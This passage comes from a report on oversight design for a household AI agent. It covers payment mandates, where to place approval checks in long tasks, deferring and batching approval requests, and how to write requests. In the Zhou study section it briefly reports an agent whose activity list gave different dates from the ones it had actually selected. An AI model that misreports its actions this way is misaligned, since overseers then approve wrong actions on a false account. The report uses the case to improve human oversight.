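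The user can approve a particular purchase at checkout or set conditions for purchases in their absence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. The process has four steps:

- The agent repeats back what it understands the user wants it to buy.
- The user approves the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and confirms their identity, for instance with a fingerprint.
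- When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a second mandate for that purchase and submits both.
- The shop checks the order against the conditions, and the payment provider checks the payment before it releases the means to pay.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to do these checks, even if either company uses a language model for other work. If a check fails, the shop or payment provider rejects the purchase. A shop that isn't sure it can supply what the user wants can also require the user to come back and confirm.

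AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out conditions that include a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees, a frequency and a range of dates. A family could let its agent pay one supermarket up to 150 dollars a week for four weeks, with a total budget of 500 dollars. If the family limited only the size of each payment, with no budget or limit on frequency, the agent could spend any amount through repeated orders of 149 dollars.

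These checks don't prevent every mistake. The agent drafts the conditions, so a parent who approves them without reading them may authorise many bad payments at once. A price limit won't stop the agent from buying the wrong shoe size. The protocol also works only if the agent, the shop and the payment provider all support it.

The text is unfinished. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software recorded a 150-dollar limit as 15,000 cents and another's read that number as dollars, the limit would become 15,000 dollars. Developers should settle the unit before families rely on the limit.

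US law already gives people some control over recurring debits from their bank accounts. Under Regulation E (eCFR, *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*), the company collecting the money, or the bank, must send written notice of the amount and date at least ten days before any debit that will differ from the previous payment or the authorised amount. Either may instead offer to notify the customer only when a payment falls outside a specified range or differs from the last one by more than an agreed amount.

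The range must be one the customer could anticipate. For a gas bill, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, the regulator's official interpretation, suggests basing the range on the lowest summer bill and the highest winter one. This is a well-designed "ask" rule because the customer hears about surprises but not about ordinary seasonal changes.

But it protects the customer less than a payment mandate does. The company "may" offer the range, so the customer can't insist on it. An amount outside the range only triggers a notice, and the payment goes ahead unless the customer tells the bank to stop it at least three business days before the payment date. If the notice arrives on time, the customer has roughly five to seven days to do this, a deadline that a family on holiday could easily miss.

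A household agent could use a similar range for bills, even where no law requires one. It could pay the electricity bill automatically if the amount is between last year's lowest and highest bills. But a fraudster could request an ordinary amount and supply a new account number, so the rule should also check the payee.

### A rule set for the example household

The rules below are illustrative, and the weekly counts are assumptions, like the household's other figures. The rules divide the 42 actions more finely than Yan's four categories do.

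| Type of action | Actions a week | Rule | Requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries and household staples | 10 | Allow at the usual shops, up to $150 an order and $300 a week; otherwise ask | 1 |
| Other purchases | 4 | Allow up to $60 if the shop accepts returns; otherwise ask | 2 |
| Bills | 4 | Allow to known accounts within last year's range; ask outside it; never pay changed bank details | 1 |
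| Calendar changes | 10 | Allow if they affect only the adult who asked; otherwise ask | 2 |
| Messages | 10 | Allow replies that the family has worded in advance; otherwise ask | 4 |
| Travel | 2 | Ask before every booking | 2 |
| Deleting things | 1 | Allow moves to the recycle bin; never delete permanently | 0 |
| Sharing private information | 1 | Never send passwords, identity documents or health details; otherwise ask | 1 |
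| **Total** | **42** | | **13** |

Thirteen requests a week take 19.5 minutes, compared with 63 minutes when the agent asks about everything. Thirteen is within the estimated range of eight to 20 requests that the household might accept, and it leaves some room for busy periods. If the other purchases tripled in December and the agent still had to ask about half of them, it would make 17 requests a week.

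Narrow rules account for much of this saving. Suppose the family used Yan's four categories instead and chose "ask" for each, as 16 of the 35 rule writers did. The agent would ask about all 20 purchases, bills and bookings, the ten messages, the deletion and the private information, for a total of 32 requests and 48 minutes a week. But it would make all ten calendar changes without asking, because none of the four categories covers commitments of somebody's time. It could, for example, commit the other parent's Saturday.

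The "never" rules produce no requests in an ordinary week, but they matter when an electricity bill arrives with new bank details. The agent tells the family that it hasn't paid, and an adult calls the supplier on a number from an old bill.

Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. A payment provider can check an amount or a payee, and an email account can block permanent deletions. Deciding whether a message to the teacher is "routine" requires judgement, so the table allows only replies that the family has already worded. A program can compare the agent's reply with the approved text and hold back any other reply, including one that mentions a child's diagnosis. Rules about calendar changes are harder to enforce because an entry may not list everyone who depends on it.

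The agent takes the other 29 actions without asking. If 3% of them are wrong, the family will have about one mistake a week to tolerate or correct, usually a minor one. The rules also apply to each action separately, so they can allow actions that cause a problem only in combination. The agent might move one parent's haircut and the other's gym class, both of which the rules allow, and leave nobody at home when the children get back from school.

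## Placing checks inside a long task

Standing rules apply to each action separately, but the steps of planning a family trip depend on one another. The agent has to find the half-term dates, choose a destination within the budget, compare flights and hotels, pay for both, arrange an airport transfer and tell the grandparents. If it reads the wrong week from the school calendar, the trip will be useless even if it does everything else correctly.

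Small error rates add up over a chain of steps like this. If the agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. A parent who checks only at the end may discover that the agent chose the wrong week after it has paid for everything. But checking all ten steps means looking at the same calendars, fares and hotel pages as the agent, which is most of the work of booking a trip.

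Errors also seem to start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering benchmark questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model located the errors and often placed them earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, so the 18% is only a rough guide. The sample also contains only failures, so we can't infer from it how often agents fail.

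### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placing of checks as a scheduling problem. They began by watching eight people supervise real agents through five tasks, including booking travel and filling an online basket with pizza ingredients. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the result of the other four. Most of them handled errors in the same four stages:

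- **Confirm:** the person compares the result with what they wanted.
- **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, they read through the steps in order until they find the first mistake.
- **Correct:** they tell the agent how to fix it.
- **Redo:** the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

People reached the correction stage in 33 of the 40 trials. In five trials they missed an error, sometimes because it was hard to say what counted as one, as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Seven of the eight participants were unhappy with checking only at the end, but one participant also said that if they had to check every step, they would rather do the task themselves.

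The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In the travel task, for instance, the agent's activity list gave July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A parent who read only the activity list would have approved the wrong dates.

### Finding the best schedule

Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *T*[*i*, *j*] be the expected time from then until the whole task is correct, and let *V*(*i*) be the lowest value of *T*[*i*, *j*] over all possible choices of *j*. If each stage takes the same time at every step, Zhou and colleagues' formula becomes

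$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\,\bigl[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\bigr].$$

*P*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that the agent gets every step from *i* + 1 to *j* right, and *F*<sub>im</sub> is the chance that its first mistake comes at step *m*.

The person always spends time confirming. If everything is right, the task continues from step *j*. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the person reads *m* − *i* steps to find it and explains the correction, and the agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*. The person now knows the steps before *m* are right, so the task continues from step *m* − 1. The formula leaves out the agent's first run, which takes equally long under any schedule. We can also drop the correction time when comparing schedules, because the person has to correct every error no matter when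 they find it.

The algorithm works backwards because the remaining time is known in advance only at the end, where it is zero once the person has verified the last step. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If the person has verified step 4, the only possible check is after step 5:

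$$V(4) = 1 + 0.15 \times \bigl(1 + 1 + V(4)\bigr), \quad \text{so} \quad V(4) = \frac{1.3}{0.85} \approx 1.53.$$

*V*(4) appears on both sides because a mistake at step 5 sends the person back to where they were. From step 3, checking after step 4 gives an expected time of 2.96 units and waiting until step 5 gives 2.39, so waiting is better. Repeating this comparison for each earlier step, back to the start, gives the full schedule.

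| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

If the agent makes no mistakes, it stops twice, after steps 2 and 5. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the agent redoes it and the next check comes after step 3. Zhou and colleagues effectively give the schedule as "1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 5". This agrees with the table if the first number in each pair is the step about to begin, although it looks like three checks.

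This schedule takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. The first check comes early because the agent has a 51% chance of making at least one mistake in the first two steps, and three more steps depend on them. The chance of at least one mistake in the last three steps is 35%. Exact placement matters less, since moving the first check one step earlier or later adds less than 5% to the expected time.

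In a 16-step simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave the agent a 75% chance of success on steps 6 to 9 and at least 90% on all the others. The best schedule had checks closer together in steps 6 to 9. When they gave every step the same chance of success, the agent needed a check after nearly every step at 70% and only a final one at 99%. In the family's trip, the most error-prone steps are probably at the start, where the agent interprets what the family wants. Copying the flight times into the calendar is much less likely to go wrong, and nothing else depends on it.

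### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community each supervised an agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, using both methods for each activity. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps.

The scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% in shopping and 7% in image editing. People spent more time confirming, but they saved more than that on diagnosis and repeated work. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker on average, because there were fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 7 preferred checking at the end.

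The time saved by intermediate checks depended on where the error came in the task. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

The agent was a simulation that worked at a fixed speed and made errors the researchers had chosen in advance. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the success rates assumed in the study, from 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and intermediate checks save nothing on those runs. The average saving would therefore probably be smaller than in the experiment, and a more reliable agent would reduce it further.

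People tried only one alternative to Zhou and colleagues' schedule, a single final check. In simulations, the schedule was slightly faster than the best random placement of checks. But we don't know whether people would do just as well with a simple rule, such as one check a third of the way through.

The model assumes that the person notices every mistake at a check. If a tired parent confirms a wrong step, the model treats everything up to that step as correct and never returns to it, so a careless early check can be worse than none. The model also assumes that the person is ready to answer as soon as the agent stops, as participants were during their 15-minute sessions.

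### When the parent is away from the screen

A parent at work may not see the request for hours. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* by Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) models this with a single number, the chance that the person is available in any given period. If a parent has a one-in-four chance of checking the agent's messages in each period, an average of three periods pass before the one in which they answer a request.

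We can add this delay to Zhou and colleagues' example by raising the time for each confirmation from one unit to four.

| Schedule | Parent present | Parent away, three units of waiting per check |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 8.96 | 27.93 |
| Check after steps 2 and 5 | 7.51 | 17.39 |
| Check only at the end | 9.68 | 16.65 |

Checking only at the end is now the fastest schedule. Mistakes cause as much rework as before, but the two-stop schedule needs about one more check on average, including checks after corrections, and with the delay that extra check takes more time than it saves. In this example, checking only at the end becomes fastest once the average wait exceeds about 2.8 units. These figures measure how soon the agent finishes, not how long the parent works, because the parent does something else during the wait. Switching time has a similar effect on the parent's own time,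 because every check adds more of it.

Saving time is a poor reason to skip a check before the agent spends money. The formula counts redoing a step as lost time, but redoing a non-refundable flight booking means buying another ticket. Suppose the agent takes four steps before it pays 900 dollars for flights, gets each right 95% of the time, and any mistake would make the tickets useless. The chance that it is about to waste the money is then 18.5%. If an attentive parent catches 80% of such mistakes, one check saves about 133 dollars on average. That is worth far more than the parent's time, even if reviewing the four steps takes ten minutes.

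Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope.

The wait also matters less if the agent can do something useful meanwhile. In Wang, Liu and Wang's model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can ask the person, search for the answer itself or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The more independent work it has, the sooner it may be worth asking, because it can keep working until the person replies. For example, if the agent isn't sure which week the family is free, it should ask at once and compare destinations until somebody replies. It can also look for the dates on the school's website and withdraw the question if it finds them.

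These results come from a mathematical model in which the person's answers and the agent's successful searches are always correct. That assumption would fail if the agent searched a website that still showed last year's term dates.

### Plan approval as the first check

The earliest possible check comes before the agent has done anything, when there is nothing to redo. Zhou and colleagues' schedule doesn't include it because their model assumes the starting point is correct. But they point out that early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal, and suggest that agents present a plan for review. Software developers already do something similar. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies joint planning before a run as one of their four kinds of oversight.

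Programmers reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they evidently find things to change, but this doesn't tell us whether their changes help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on everyday tasks. The study recruited 347 people online to work in a simulated environment with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It analysed results from 248 of them, excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started, some could approve or change each action as it went along, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

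| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Supervise the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The original plan put both transactions into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed the second. Editing let people split the step, but most of them still got the wrong result. The plan for the alarms was already perfect, and people's edits made it worse. Editing also worsened the good plans for a flight booking and the trip to Japan.

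The trip to Japan shows a mistake that plan approval can't catch. The plan correctly had the assistant offer several itineraries and let the user choose one. In the automatic runs, the assistant often chose one that didn't match the request. Only a person who supervised the actions could correct this, and most of those who had the chance didn't. Across the study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended wrongly, so approving a good plan doesn't remove the need for a later check.

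People were also poor judges of the plans. In the three tasks that started with a flawed plan, at most 27% of participants in any group trusted the plan to a degree that matched its quality. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look convincing. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and saw no room for improvement. Being involved in both the plan and the actions also increased people's mental load.

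Editing may have done harm partly because the format was rigid, with each main step having to become exactly one action. A parent who can reply "not the Thursday flight" doesn't have to rewrite a numbered list, and is less likely to break a good plan by accident. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also couldn't revise the plan once the assistant had started, even if they then noticed a missing step.

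No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly with a newer model. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a planning tool, AMBIPOM, that might prevent some of the damage. People can tell the planner in a chat what to change, or edit a diagram of the plan themselves. The software can also split or merge steps for them and keep the plan's structure valid. This would have helped with the currency exchanges, but it wouldn't alert anyone to a plan built around the wrong week.

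### A schedule for the family's trip

For the trip, two stops and a report seem a reasonable compromise:

- **Before the search:** a parent approves the dates, the travellers, the budget and the list of things to book.
- **Before the first non-refundable payment:** a parent checks the exact flights and hotel against those dates and that budget.
- **After the bookings:** the agent reports what it has booked and puts the times in the calendar, without stopping.

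At the second stop, the family also chooses between acceptable options, such as a cheaper flight and one at a better hour. Participants who supervised agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were frustrated when the agent made such choices without consulting them, even though it asked before placing an order. If the agent names both the flights and the hotel when it asks, one answer can satisfy the family's rule that it must ask before every booking.

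While waiting for the parent to reply, the agent can keep comparing transfers and insurance, but the fare may rise. If the flights cost 900 dollars when the agent asks, the parent could approve up to 950. The agent would then need to stop again only if the price passed that limit or the seats sold out.

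## Bundling requests and choosing when to send them

Under its standing rules, the example household still gets 13 approval requests a week. The agent may need an approval while the parent is in a meeting or bathing a child, but it doesn't have to ask right away. It can wait until the parent seems free, or collect several requests into a digest and send them together at a set time. Waiting delays the agent's work, so it is only worthwhile if the interruptions would be worse for the family than the delay.

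### Where the 23 minutes come from

Gloria Mark's team at the University of California, Irvine, shadowed office workers and timed everything they did. Mark told Gallup that people resumed 82% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They usually did about two other tasks first. The 23-minute figure is often cited as the time people need to refocus after an interruption, but it measures how long they stayed away from a task, including any useful work they did in the meantime. It doesn't measure how long they took to concentrate again once they returned. UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016) also gives it as the time people take to return to their work.

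The published figure is slightly different. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind*, observed 24 managers, analysts and software developers and found an average absence of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so a few very long absences probably pulled the average well above the typical one. Writers sometimes cite *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) for such a figure, but that paper doesn't contain one.

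If every approval request really took up 23 minutes, the 42 requests the household would get without any rules would take up more than 16 hours a week.

### What an interruption costs

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. When people switched to their email after an alert, they spent an average of 9.5 minutes there and in other programs before they reopened anything they had been working on. The average for instant messages was 8 minutes. They then took another 11 to 16.5 minutes to get properly back to the earlier work, partly because they cycled through several open programs first. After 27% of alerts, they stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had been using.

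The study had no comparison period without alerts, and people also interrupt themselves, so we can't attribute all of that time to the alerts. But participants seemed largely unaware of how long they spent on other things after switching. A parent who picks up the phone to approve a grocery order may stay to read the class group chat. The assumed switching time of 1 minute is therefore probably too low for a parent doing concentrated work, though it may be too high for one waiting at the school gate.

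The main harm from interruptions may be stress rather than lost time. In the 2008 experiment, Mark and colleagues had 48 people, mostly German university students, answer a batch of emails while a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, participants finished in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions. They wrote shorter emails and made no more errors, but their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interrupted people took longer but felt no more stress. The effect evidently depends on the task and the people, and neither study took place in a home.

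### Waiting for a natural break

*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that holds back a computer's notifications until the user reaches a break in their work. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which notifications in the middle of a task caused people to take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious. In Iqbal and Bailey's own controlled studies, notifications were less disruptive when they arrived at a break, and even less so at larger breaks. For a programmer, a small break might come between editing some code and testing it, a medium one between two files in the same project, and a large one when they leave the project to choose some music.

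Software can find some of these breaks by itself. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, report that people felt less frustrated and reacted faster when software held notifications until a break than when it delivered them immediately. The software detected breaks reasonably well but was worse at judging their size.

Housework has breaks too. Iqbal and Bailey cite research in which people watched videos of others folding clothes, washing dishes and making beds, and generally agreed on where one unit of activity ended and the next began. But Oasis works from activity on a desktop computer, and an agent can't see that the dishes are done. The agent would have to use weaker signs, such as the end of a meeting in the calendar or the parent unlocking the phone for some other reason.

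Asking about a hotel while the parent is already reading about the trip may make the request more welcome without making it less stressful or saving time. The office workers whom Mark and colleagues observed in 2005 described interruptions about their current work as helpful. In the 2008 experiment, though, interruptions on the same topic as the task were about as stressful as unrelated ones, and participants took about as long over their emails with either kind.

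### Bounded deferral

An agent that waits for a good moment may wait too long. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studied a solution called bounded deferral. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the software holds it until they are free or a fixed time limit passes, whichever comes first.

Short limits on how long to delay an alert were enough for office workers. Horvitz and colleagues tracked 113 people at their company over three working days, using each person's own rules for when they counted as busy, such as during a conversation near the computer. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. The researchers also compared a week of two employees' email with their busy periods. A four-minute limit would have reduced the alerts that arrived while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one employee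 and from 80 to none for the other. These figures were calculated from logs, so they don't show how the two employees would have felt about the delays.

A parent's busy spells, such as a meeting or the school run, often last much longer than 43 seconds, so a household agent needs longer limits. The limit should also depend on the request. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the choice of deferral time as a formal decision problem, but a family can get by with subtraction:

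$$\text{latest sending time} = \text{deadline} - \text{usual time to reply} - \text{time to act}.$$

Suppose a hotel will hold a room until 3:00 pm. The parent sometimes takes two hours to answer messages at work, and the agent needs ten minutes to complete the booking, so the agent should send the request by 12:50 pm. If the parent's calendar shows a meeting that ends at 11:00 am, the agent can wait until just after the meeting.

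### The experiment on batching notifications

For requests that can wait until evening, there is no need to look for a gap in the working day. The best evidence on collecting messages together comes from Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. They studied 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them employed. After a week of normal phone use, an app changed how each person's notifications arrived for the next two weeks. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four groups:

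- notifications as usual
- one batch every hour
- three batches a day, at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm
- no notifications

In every group, people could still open an app at any time to look for messages.

People who received notifications in three batches a day scored lower than those with normal notifications on inattention (2.08 versus 2.52 on a 5-point scale) and daily stress (2.42 versus 2.81 on a 7-point scale). They also felt more productive and unlocked their phones about a third less often. Two sentences in the paper state the stress and productivity results backwards, but its data table and conclusions support the direction given here. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted.

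Withholding notifications entirely did not help people concentrate, and it made them more anxious and more worried about missing something important. People who received three batches a day also worried more about missing something, but their general anxiety did not rise significantly. A household might have the same worry about a digest unless it trusts the agent to send urgent requests separately.

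Fitz and colleagues measured more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. They also excluded 108 people who completed too few of the daily surveys. Participants did not notice the benefits when the researchers asked them several weeks later.

Other studies of people who turned notifications off had mixed results. In a two-week field study of office workers (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010), some checked their email more often without notifications, while others checked it less. According to Iqbal and Bailey's summary, people preferred to keep notifications despite the interruptions, because otherwise they had to keep checking for new messages. An earlier experiment by Kushlev and colleagues found that people paid better attention with notifications silenced. Fitz and colleagues suggest this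 was because participants could turn notifications back on whenever they liked, whereas the app controlled them in the later study. A household agent should therefore send the digest on schedule and also let people open the list of waiting requests at any time.

None of this shows how much a digest from one agent would help. The app in the experiment batched every notification on the phone, and Fitz and colleagues cite an estimate that people receive more than 60 a day. The example household's agent sends about two requests a day, so bundling them would leave nearly all interruptions unchanged.

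### How often to send a digest

A rough calculation can help choose a schedule. Let *T* be the number of days between digests, *s* the switching time in minutes, and *r* the number of requests a day (in earlier formulas, *r* was the reading time). Let *d* be the harm from delaying one request by one day, expressed in minutes of the family's time.

Each digest costs one switch, so switching costs *s*/*T* minutes a day. If requests arise evenly, each waits half the interval on average, and the delay costs *rdT*/2 minutes a day. The total is

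$$C(T) = \frac{s}{T} + \frac{rdT}{2}.$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −*s*/*T*² + *rd*/2 = 0, so the best interval is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{rd}}.$$

For six requests a day, a switching time of 1 minute and a delay penalty of half a minute, *T* is the square root of 2/3, or about 0.8 days. The table compares this with other schedules. Reading adds three minutes a day under every schedule.

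| Schedule | Switching, minutes a day | Delay, minutes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request at once | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Every 8 hours | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Every 0.8 days | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Once a day | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Every 2 days | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Once a week | 0.1 | 10.5 | 10.6 |

A digest sent every 0.8 days would arrive at a different hour each time. Sending it at the same time every day is only slightly worse, and the family can choose an hour when they are usually free.

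These figures are for an agent that asks about everything. The family's rules cut the requests to 13 a week, so a daily digest saves little, reducing switching plus delay from 13 minutes a week to about 10. But if each interruption takes five minutes instead of one, the digest saves almost 27 minutes a week. A parent who often loses their place in difficult work therefore gains much more from a digest than one whose day is already full of small tasks.

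Adding a request to a digest that is going out anyway also costs an estimated 38 cents or so in reading and delay, compared with 75 cents for a separate interruption. A designer might therefore have the agent ask about more things, but the estimate doesn't include the approval fatigue that a longer digest could cause.

### Keeping urgent requests separate

The formula uses one delay cost for every request, so a single urgent request can make the result useless. Suppose five of the day's six requests have a delay cost of half a minute per day, as before, but the sixth has a delay cost of 60 minutes per day, perhaps because a fare is rising. The average is now about 10.4 minutes, and the formula recommends a digest roughly every four hours. Switching and delay would then total about 11 minutes a day, nearly twice the total for sending all six requests immediately. With one digest a day, the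 total would be about 32 minutes.

If the agent sends the urgent request separately and puts the other five in a daily digest, the total falls to about 3.3 minutes. The family needs both channels, because sending every request as promptly as the fare requires would interrupt people needlessly.

The harm from most real delays doesn't grow steadily, as it does in the formula. A school form due on Friday can wait until Thursday night without harm, but may be useless on Saturday. The agent can check whether the parent would still have time to answer after the next digest arrives. If not, it should use bounded deferral and send the request separately.

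The agent also needs to check why something is urgent. A closing date on the school's own website is a good reason to interrupt somebody, but "only two rooms left" may be a sales technique. Fraudsters create urgency too, so the agent should apply its usual rules for bills to one that requires payment today to a new bank account.

### Rules for a digest

A digest should group requests by the decision the family has to make, even if the actions are in different apps. If a swimming lesson moves, the agent may need to change two calendars and write to the teacher, but the parent has only one decision to make. The digest still has to list all three actions, because a parent could agree to the new time but object to the message.

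The agent should first list any items that differ from the family's usual pattern, such as a new payee or an unusually large order. Parents may read later items less carefully, or stop halfway because a child has woken up.

Each item also needs a default action, which the agent will take at a set time if nobody answers. A parent who doesn't reply may agree, may be undecided or may not have opened the message. In the British laundry trial, no resident replied "GO" to a suggested change. If that agent had treated silence as consent, it would have rescheduled washes that people didn't want to move.

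An agent should never treat silence as consent to something irreversible. If no one answers, it should usually leave things as they are or do something the family's rules already allow. If the rules permit, it can also take a reversible step to keep an option open, such as making a reservation with free cancellation.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the agent doesn't book a 40-dollar place on a school trip before registration closes, the child may miss the trip. A booking that is 95% likely to be right has an expected loss of only 2 dollars, so a parent could reasonably prefer the agent to go ahead. The parent can give permission in advance with a standing rule that allows school trips up to 50 dollars, so the agent doesn't have to guess why nobody replied. Without such a rule, the agent should ask again through the urgent channel before the deadline and say plainly in the digest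 that the place will be lost without a reply.

Under Regulation E, by contrast, an unusual debit goes ahead if the customer ignores the notice. But the customer has already authorised the series of payments, whereas a household agent's new proposal has no prior authorisation.

### The danger of "approve all"

A digest makes it tempting to add a button that approves everything. The button is harmless if the parent has read every item, but it also lets a parent approve all the requests without reading any of them.

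The experiments described so far don't measure how such a button would affect the catch rate. The notifications that Fitz and colleagues batched didn't require approval, and participants in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments answered requests one at a time. The closest evidence is that many Claude Code users choose broad permissions when offered, but these users are programmers.

Approving requests without reading them could cost a household more than the saved time is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the household's 13 weekly requests are wrong, each mistake costs 60 dollars, and a parent who reads the requests catches 80% of the mistakes. Over a year, the agent would make about 34 wrong proposals, and the parent would stop 27 of them. If on half of the evenings the parent pressed "approve all" without reading, 13 or 14 more mistakes would go through, at a cost of roughly 810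 dollars. The parent would save less than three hours of reading, worth about 85 dollars.

Even without an "approve all" button, a parent can press six separate buttons without reading the digest. Anthropic's testers had no such button and still missed most of the dangerous commands. Separate buttons do at least let the parent reject one item without delaying the rest.

A reasonable compromise is to allow group approval only for similar, reversible items with a visible total, such as three returnable pieces of school uniform for 85 dollars. Anything irreversible or in the exceptions section would need its own answer. If a parent always approves a certain kind of group without reading it, and is happy with the results, a narrow "allow" rule would more accurately reflect what they are doing.

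### One day's digest for the example household

On a busy Wednesday, the agent needs approval for five actions, when the average is just under two a day. One concerns the hotel room on hold until 3:00 pm. The agent asks about it separately at 11:05 am, after the parent's meeting, and saves the other four for the digest at 8:15 pm, when the children are in bed. The table outlines the digest.

| Item | What the agent reports or proposes | If nobody answers |
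|---|---|---|
| **Exception:** electricity bill | The bill has new bank details, so the agent has not paid it. An adult should call the supplier on the number from an old bill. | The bill stays unpaid. The agent raises it again on Thursday, eight days before it is due. |
| **Exception:** groceries | The order comes to $163 because of a birthday party, which is above the $150 limit. The shop needs the final list by 11:00 pm. | The agent orders the usual items for $112, without the party food. |
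| Saturday swimming | The teacher can move the lesson from 10:00 to 11:30. The agent would change both parents' calendars and send the teacher a reply. | The lesson stays at 10:00, and the agent changes and sends nothing. |
| School fair | The class teacher is looking for volunteers. The agent has drafted an offer to help for one hour. | The draft stays unsent, and the agent asks again on Thursday. |
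| For information | The agent paid the water bill, which was within its usual range, and added a dentist appointment for the adult who asked. | Nothing further happens. |

The four actions in the digest require only three decisions, because the calendar change and the reply about swimming belong together. The digest has no "approve all" button.

Assuming each switch takes 1 minute and reading about each action takes 30 seconds, five separate requests would take 7.5 minutes, while the hotel request and the digest would take 4.5 minutes together. Neither total includes the electricity notice or the report, which somebody would have to read either way. If both parents fall asleep before opening the digest, the family gets its usual groceries, the party food still has to be bought, and the other decisions wait until Thursday.

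## Writing the request and choosing who receives it

A parent reading Wednesday's digest needs to judge each item in a few seconds. Whether they can depends on what the agent tells them and whether they are the right person to ask.

### What a request should contain

Suppose the agent has found school shoes for Leo, one of the two children, for $64. The family's rules let it spend up to $60 without approval, so it has to ask. A poor request would be:

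> The agent wants to submit a form on this website. Allow or deny?

A parent can't tell from this that pressing "allow" will buy anything. They would have to open the website themselves or trust the agent. The agent could write this instead:

> **Buy black school shoes for Leo, size 3, for $64?**
>
> - Delivery on Thursday, paid with the joint card.
> - **Unusual:** the family has not bought from this shop before.
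> - **Assumed:** Leo still takes size 3, as in March, and the cheapest pair that arrives before Monday will do.
> - **Undo:** free returns for 30 days if he hasn't worn them outside.
>
> *Buy / Change the size / See two other pairs / Don't buy*

The parent now knows the effect, the full cost, what differs from usual, what the agent assumed and how to reverse the purchase. The request is about 70 words long, so at four words a second the parent can read it in less than 20 seconds and use the rest of the example household's 30 seconds to think.

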